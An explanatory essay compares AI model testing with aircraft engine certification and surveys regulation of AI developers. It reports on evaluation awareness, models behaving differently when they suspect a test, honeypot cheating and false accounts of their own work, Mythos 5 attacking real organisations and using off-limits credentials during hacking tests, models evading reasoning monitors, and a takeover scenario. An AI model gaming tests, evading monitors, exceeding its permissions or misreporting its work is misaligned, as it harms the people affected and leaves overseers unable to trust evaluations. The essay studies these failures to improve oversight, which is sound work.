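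The best reply draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an expert on industrial accidents whom another reader mentioned. In her approach, engineers specify the outcomes that must not happen and the states in which those outcomes become possible, rather than everything the system does. They then design the system to stay out of those states. The reader gave the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers would try to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm.

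For the email agent, this answers much of Byrnes's objection. Nobody can write down the correct response to every message, but a developer can write a rule that private email must not go to strangers and have ordinary software enforce it. His point about loopholes has less force when the agent cannot change that software, although an agent skilled at breaking into computers might be able to. Such limits also get harder to write as the agent's job grows. An assistant that sorts email doesn't need to write to strangers, but one that runs a company has to write to them all day, and much of what it sends them will be confidential.

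## Does an AI system behave in a test as it will in use?

The 30,000 clean trials in the email agent's safety case are weak evidence of safety if the agent behaves differently with a real customer. Engine makers do not have this worry about their blades, because a blade responds to a bird the same way on a test stand as over a runway.

A language model may infer from the contents of a test that the scenario is staged. For example, the test might use a mailbox that holds only six messages, one of which contains a password that nobody would send by email. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

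A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term evaluation invariance for acting the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Results from an invariant model would still be valid even if it recognised every test. Anthropic asks for this invariance in its written principles for Claude.

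### How researchers measure awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions the possibility. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases.

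Other developers' models show the same tendency. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra was aware of being tested, according to its system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

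Counting a model's remarks about being tested can mislead, because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention testing more often for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently.

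Researchers therefore also look inside the model. A neural network computes its answer through millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to recognisable ideas. In about 29 per cent of Mythos Preview's test transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering that it might be being tested, though it had not said so.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's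 behaviour. The choices could have been better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

The 96 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of tempting situations that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations that present such situations, testers will see it misbehave in 0.8 per cent of them. If it suspects a test in 5 per cent of such situations in real use, it will misbehave in 19 per cent of them, about 24 times as often. If it suspected a test equally often in both, the two rates would be equal and the test would be accurate.

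Testers could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, which would leave 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model failed in none of the 40, testers could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 7.5 per cent. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways, for instance because they contained less temptation to misbehave.

### Does awareness change what a model does?

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a system's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and keep everything else the same. OpenAI has done this most directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. The models made these decisions during long tasks, when an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

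All six models did worse in the tests than in use. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might ignore a warning to finish the task.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose substantially improved the results, and naming a wrong one made them substantially worse. So a model's guess about a test's purpose can matter more than its awareness of being tested. The comparison with real use is less certain, because it depends on finding real decisions that match the staged ones.

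*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment in which a model cheated far less when told it was being tested, which is the effect people fear. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that offers the model an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

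The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Runs were expensive, so peralice tested only the wording that had seemed to have the most effect in earlier work, which may make the effect look larger than it typically is. The result also conflicts less with OpenAI's than it seems to, because a line about measuring agent behaviour reveals something about the test's purpose as well as the fact that there is a test.

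Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average across a wider set of honeypots, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a flaw. In some honeypot runs it described its solutions inaccurately, which peralice at first took for mistakes by the grader. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved only on traps it can recognise. If that is right, a score based on honeypots alone would overstate how honest the model is.

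Anthropic has varied models' awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. Researchers compare a model's activations on texts that look like a test with its activations on texts that don't, and use the difference as a direction that represents being in a test. They then weaken that direction while the model works. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse when they did this. In Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. Some of the change may be a side effect of adjusting the activations, but this is the most direct evidence that awareness of being tested was making these models look better than they were.

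Sometimes a model behaves worse because it believes it is in a simulation. In one of the 2026 hacking-test incidents, Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt that test and found that the model often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about simulations. That seems sensible, since a model that makes this mistake in a test can also make it in use.

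### Crash tests, cyclists and Volkswagen

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Car makers run crash tests, which give a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. People then drive the cars in quiet places, where a steering fault would probably show up. If something still goes wrong, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents, followed by a recall.

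He gives four reasons why AI may not work like this, and two of them concern tests that a model can recognise. He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while seeming unusually clean and was later found to have run a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, they may have made it more honest, or they may have made it better at deception or at judging when somebody would catch it.

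*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that when Anthropic and the UK institute compared models after the Mythos 5 incident, they disagreed about whether newer ones behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

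Karnofsky draws his other reason from *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father until he gives them his kingdom. Developers can still modify a model or shut it down while they are testing it. If many copies of it later had the chance to take control permanently, they would be in a situation that no test had contained. Testers can simulate that situation, but a model that can recognise the simulation might behave differently in the real situation.

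The remaining reasons are that current systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters, and that future ones may be far beyond human understanding. The first reason is weaker than it was in 2022, because researchers have now seen some of this behaviour. In a test, Fable 5.2 gave a false account of its own work.

Cars are a less reassuring example than they seem, and Karnofsky himself mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test. According to a US Environmental Protection Agency notice of violation from September 2015, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted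 amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

An ordinary engineered product can behave differently in a test if somebody builds it to. Modern jet engines also have control computers, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle try something similar with them. The difference between machines and AI is therefore smaller than it would be if only AI could detect a test.

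Still, Volkswagen's cheating was easier to deal with than the same behaviour in an AI model. Engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI developer may train such behaviour into a model unintentionally, leaving no line of code to find. Volkswagen's software also detected tests from a few known measurements. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35. A language model can respond to any detail of the text, and testers do not know which details reveal that it is a test.

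### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to judge evidence of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the argument on eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, and that they are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive fault in their aims that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a fault, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

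Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

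The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

METR's reason for agreeing is a weak basis for approving later models. It is a bit like approving a fan because the engine is too small for a loose blade to get through the casing, a reason that no longer applies once somebody builds a bigger engine. As the models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on its tests and safeguards, the parts of the argument that METR doubted.

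Anthropic had raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" by the time it released Mythos 5.1 in September, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. Without those incidents, it might well have kept the rating at "very low".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but describes judgements about the added risk from each new model as ultimately "a function of vibes".

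### Change after the test

A test result can also go out of date because the system changes. For engines, the rules on type design guard against this. AI developers have an easier job than engine makers in one way, because every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be exactly the same, which is never quite true of fan blades.

But developers replace the weights often, and evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the UK institute did not get to test before release. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it based its misalignment risk rating on the August report, although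 the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

A company can reasonably apply an assessment of one model to later models if the assessment's limits are clear. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) has since argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on public sale. Regular assessments could also cover models that a company uses only internally, though a model released just after one assessment would not be covered until the next.

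The product can change a good deal even when the weights do not. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a programming benchmark because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. In July, users had complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside testing firm found that the weights were the same but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

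This kind of substitution matters for safety too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release was against the fallback model. Testing only the main model would have missed all of them.

A business can also train a model further for its own purposes, which is called fine-tuning. The emergent misalignment experiment showed that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Instructions also affect behaviour. One added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths, and a different sentence could presumably increase it.

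Engine makers can use the critical impact parameter to judge whether some modifications require a new test. AI developers have no such parameter, so they cannot tell from the size of a change how much it will affect behaviour. It would be safer to start from the rule for aviation software tools, under which old evidence counts only if the applicant shows that it still applies. For the email agent, that could mean the following.

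| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning for a narrow task | Everything, including behaviour unrelated to the new training |
| New tool or permission | Every hazard the new power creates, plus the old attacks delivered through it |
| New instructions or filters | All the automated tests, and the slower tests by people if any result gets worse by more than chance would explain |
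| New fallback model | The same tests as the main model |
| New language or type of customer | Fresh trials drawn from the new conditions |

Automated tests are easy enough to repeat after nearly every change. The main disagreement will be over when to repeat tests that need skilled people or outside evaluators, which can take weeks. The developer should compare each version with the last one that had the full set of tests, because small changes can add up, as CFM's changes to the Kegworth fan blade may have done.

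### What developers can do about it

Developers can make tests more realistic, so that a system has fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has also started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Tracking it is probably the most useful step, because it shows how far off the tests are and in which direction.

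Realistic tests can be dangerous, however. The UK institute gave agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Some of those controls may make the tests look more artificial.

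Monitoring an AI system in use avoids the question of realism, because it covers what the system does in deployment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitor for agents working inside the company. Small classifiers read the model's activations, another model reviews the case, and automated investigators examine it further before people respond. OpenAI tests the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

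A monitor has to catch a problem before it causes harm, just as a blade inspection has to find a crack before the blade breaks. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

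Developers can also release a system in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) calls it the first model since GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. Anthropic still offers different levels of access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

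Anthropic did this mainly to prevent misuse, so it is only indirect evidence that staged release reveals faults. But a limited release could still be a useful test. If 1,000 people each gave an agent 20 tasks a day for a month, they would produce 600,000 real tasks. If none went wrong, and somebody would have noticed any failure, the failure rate would probably be below one in 200,000 for tasks like theirs. Early users may be more careful than later ones, however, or attract fewer attackers, and a limited release cannot show what happens when millions of agents are in use.

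Finally, researchers can study the model's internals, which is how Anthropic found that models had suspected they were being tested without saying so. But readings of activations can be wrong, and Anthropic relies on a judge to interpret them. For now they are more useful for checking a test than for replacing it. If Anthropic suppressed each new model's awareness of being tested and published how much its behaviour changed, outsiders could tell whether the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 reflected a minor flaw in the tests or was a reason to distrust them.

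## Who can require a test and stop a release?

Rolls-Royce had to test the RB211 by firing birds into it, and it could not have decided for itself that a bad result was good enough to put the engine into service. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, decide what counts as a pass, and decide whether to release a model that does badly. A few laws now restrict these choices, but much less than aviation law restricts an engine maker's.

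### Who approves an engine

The Air Registration Board, which had to approve the RB211, was a non-profit company rather than a government department. It was founded in 1937, and its council included aircraft makers, airlines and insurers. The government was paying for much of the RB211's development, so it probably helped that a separate body judged the engine. But the makers' seats on the council gave the industry a say in its own supervision. The new Civil Aviation Authority took over the Board's work in 1972.

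Today the FAA and EASA can require tests and stop a release for most large engines. The manufacturer and the authority first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the engine meets them. The manufacturer then runs and pays for the tests, often with officials watching. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type certificate. Without one, no airline can legally use the engine to carry passengers. The authority can also ground an aircraft later if a danger appears.

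An engine maker does a lot of its own testing, but the certification authority writes the pass criterion and makes the final decision. This works only if the authority understands what it is approving.

### When the maker does the checking

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself, under the FAA's supervision. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated about a third of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

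The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

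Boeing had changed MCAS during flight testing in 2016. The original version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final one by 2.5 degrees, including at low speeds. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the simulator result but did not tell the agency.

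Levy and Perl write that no airliner crash has come from a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. The 737 MAX crashes don't contradict this, because MCAS did roughly what its written requirements called for. The requirements were wrong, and the people best placed to notice worked for Boeing, which wrote them.

Delegation was part of the problem, but the FAA was also slow to use the legal power it had throughout to stop the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It told pilots how to respond and left the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

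Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and EASA carried out its own review before it let the MAX fly in Europe again. Before the Kegworth crash, however, the British authority had accepted the American approval of the engine almost automatically. A second independent review is expensive, but it gives some protection when the first authority has become too close to the manufacturer.

### What the law required of AI developers in December 2026

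The table compares the main rules. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these.

| Rules | Is a test compulsory? | Who sets the pass mark? | Can a public body block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and EASA engine rules | Yes | The authority | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the developer | Mostly after release, by ordering a withdrawal |
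| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Yes | The developer | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but release needs no approval |
| California's SB 53 | No specific test | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No specific test | The developer | No |
| US federal law on frontier models | No | Nobody | No |
| US vehicle safety rules | Yes for crash protection, no for a computer's driving | The regulator, where a test exists | It can order recalls, and some states require permits |
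| US medical device rules | Evidence of safety, for most riskier devices | The regulator, case by case | Yes, for those devices |

The EU AI Act comes closest to aviation on paper. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Developers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse. Before they put the system on the market, they must test it against measures and probability thresholds fixed in advance. A bird-ingestion test works in nearly the same way, except that under the Act the developer chooses the threshold.

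Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that states an acceptable level of risk as a number. They also cite the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that developers largely certify their own systems under the EU AI Act. This is true for most high-risk uses, but an outside body must check some biometric systems and regulated products.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The imaginary email agent would probably not count as high-risk unless someone used it for a listed purpose such as screening job applicants.

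The model that the agent runs on might be subject to different duties, which the EU did not postpone. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of such models to evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office was to gain its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, and the May agreement on the amendments did not change that date, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

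A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. Developers that sign it must define levels of risk, state in advance which they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. They must also involve outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that they could not find anyone qualified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign. The code is useful because it lets a regulator hold a company to its own promises, but a company with lax criteria could still satisfy much of it.

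California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

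The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, known as the RAISE Act, that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and made the act much more like California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

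### Washington and the testing institutes

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models. A 2023 executive order imposed some testing requirements, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. According to press reports, the White House was considering a working group in May 2026 that could oversee tests before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) summarised these reports for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

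On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their products from hacking other systems. The accord is "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

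Checking a system against its designers' intentions is a weak test if those intentions are flawed, as they were with MCAS. The accord could still lead to something firmer. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he did not say what powers it would have.

Governments have skilled testers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. Anthropic could therefore release Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's test, whereas an engine maker needs the FAA's approval.

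### Cars and medical devices

Some AI systems fall under older regulators because of what they do. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which include crash tests with pass marks. NHTSA checks some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall. It has no equivalent of a driving test for the software in a driverless taxi, so Waymo did not need its approval before changing how its taxis predicted traffic around school buses. States can be stricter. California requires permits for driverless cars, which allowed it to take Cruise off the road. In Europe, carmakers need an authority's approval before they can sell a new type of vehicle.

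Medical devices are regulated more like aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most of the riskier devices before sale and can refuse them. For many, the manufacturer has to show only that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, so the standard depends on the older product. A 2016 law exempts some software that only advises doctors from the FDA's authority, and the Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

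AI is harder to certify than engines partly because developers keep changing their models, and the FDA has a good answer to this problem. Since late 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a medical device together with a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for a model that a company retrains on new data for the same task, but it would work less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer often doesn't know what the next version will be able to do.

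### What companies have agreed to

The largest developers have written their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. These frameworks can be demanding, and a developer may well delay a model because of them. But the company that wrote the framework can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas an engine maker can't get a lighter bird for its bird-strike test just because a competitor used one.

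Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most AI developers have. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. It could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, so the new terms give METR more independence. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

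OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if a model is already on sale, because customers would be using it before the findings were published.

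Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank examiner works for a public body that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish its findings. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and legislators can use findings like this.

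### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to give a public body the power that METR lacks. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) follows the example of the FAA and proposes compulsory tests by a qualified third party for AI models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The testers could be a government agency or private bodies that the government licenses and inspects.

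Amodei says he would not have supported this a few years earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore began by supporting transparency laws such as California's.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. Developers would have to assess a model when they begin to train it or use it internally, because it can go wrong or be stolen before it goes on sale. The government could stop a training run as well as a release. In *AI*, a technology business newsletter, Parekh (2026) describes the combined effect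 as close to requiring a licence to train a model.

Aviation has no such licence. Rolls-Royce could build and break as many Hyfil fans as it could afford, and the authorities became involved only when it wanted to fly one. Amodei has a reason to ask for more, since AI models have already harmed outside organisations during tests. If the main danger can arise before release, a check at release comes too late. But a regulator deciding whether to stop a training run would have much less evidence than the FAA does, because nobody can fully test a model before its training is finished.

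David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but a business that makes many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

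He is partly right, because a fixed testing cost would burden small developers more than large ones. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of that revenue on testing a model, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half of its revenue. The market for large jet engines is also a worrying precedent because only a few companies compete in it, although the cost of developing an engine would probably keep most newcomers out even without certification.

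But the June version of the plan applied only above a threshold of computing power, and few start-ups train models that large. Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that would cover every customised version. Exempting those versions is also risky, because fine-tuning can have wide side effects. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A sensible compromise might be to run a cheaper set of automated tests on customised models and the full set on the model they are built on, but somebody would have to show that the cheaper tests catch enough problems.

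According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather let people sue for the harm AI does. New EU rules on defective products will strengthen that remedy from 9 December 2026. They will explicitly cover software, and an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Amodei also wants to keep liability, but he would base it on fault and thinks it is not enough alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

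Amodei seems right about this for the largest risks. Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent harm that it could be made to pay for, but much less reason to prevent harm if the damages would exceed everything it owns or if nobody could trace the harm to a particular model. Aviation has both liability and certification, and few people suggest that either makes the other unnecessary.

The proposal's prospects are poor for now. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but according to Parekh it did not say who would enforce them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and senators are preparing a bill, but it would need Trump's signature. His vice-president has praised the administration's preference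 for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Independent auditors, and tests that go out of date

A government that wanted to require tests would need people to run or check them, and most of the experts work for the developers. The FAA dealt with the same shortage of experts by relying on Boeing's employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors who would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff, and would examine the whole company as well as each model.

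Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and concede that the top two are not yet feasible. The FAA's oversight of Boeing on MCAS would presumably have scored low on this scale, because the agency depended on the company to tell it what had changed.

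An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways of paying auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They take this idea from accounting, where the US created such a body in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

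Any fixed test can go out of date, and regulators can be slow to update it. The FAA took more than fourteen years after the Hudson landing to require a new core test. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable within about five months in 2026. Brundage and colleagues say that even an audit that is accurate when signed may mislead within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

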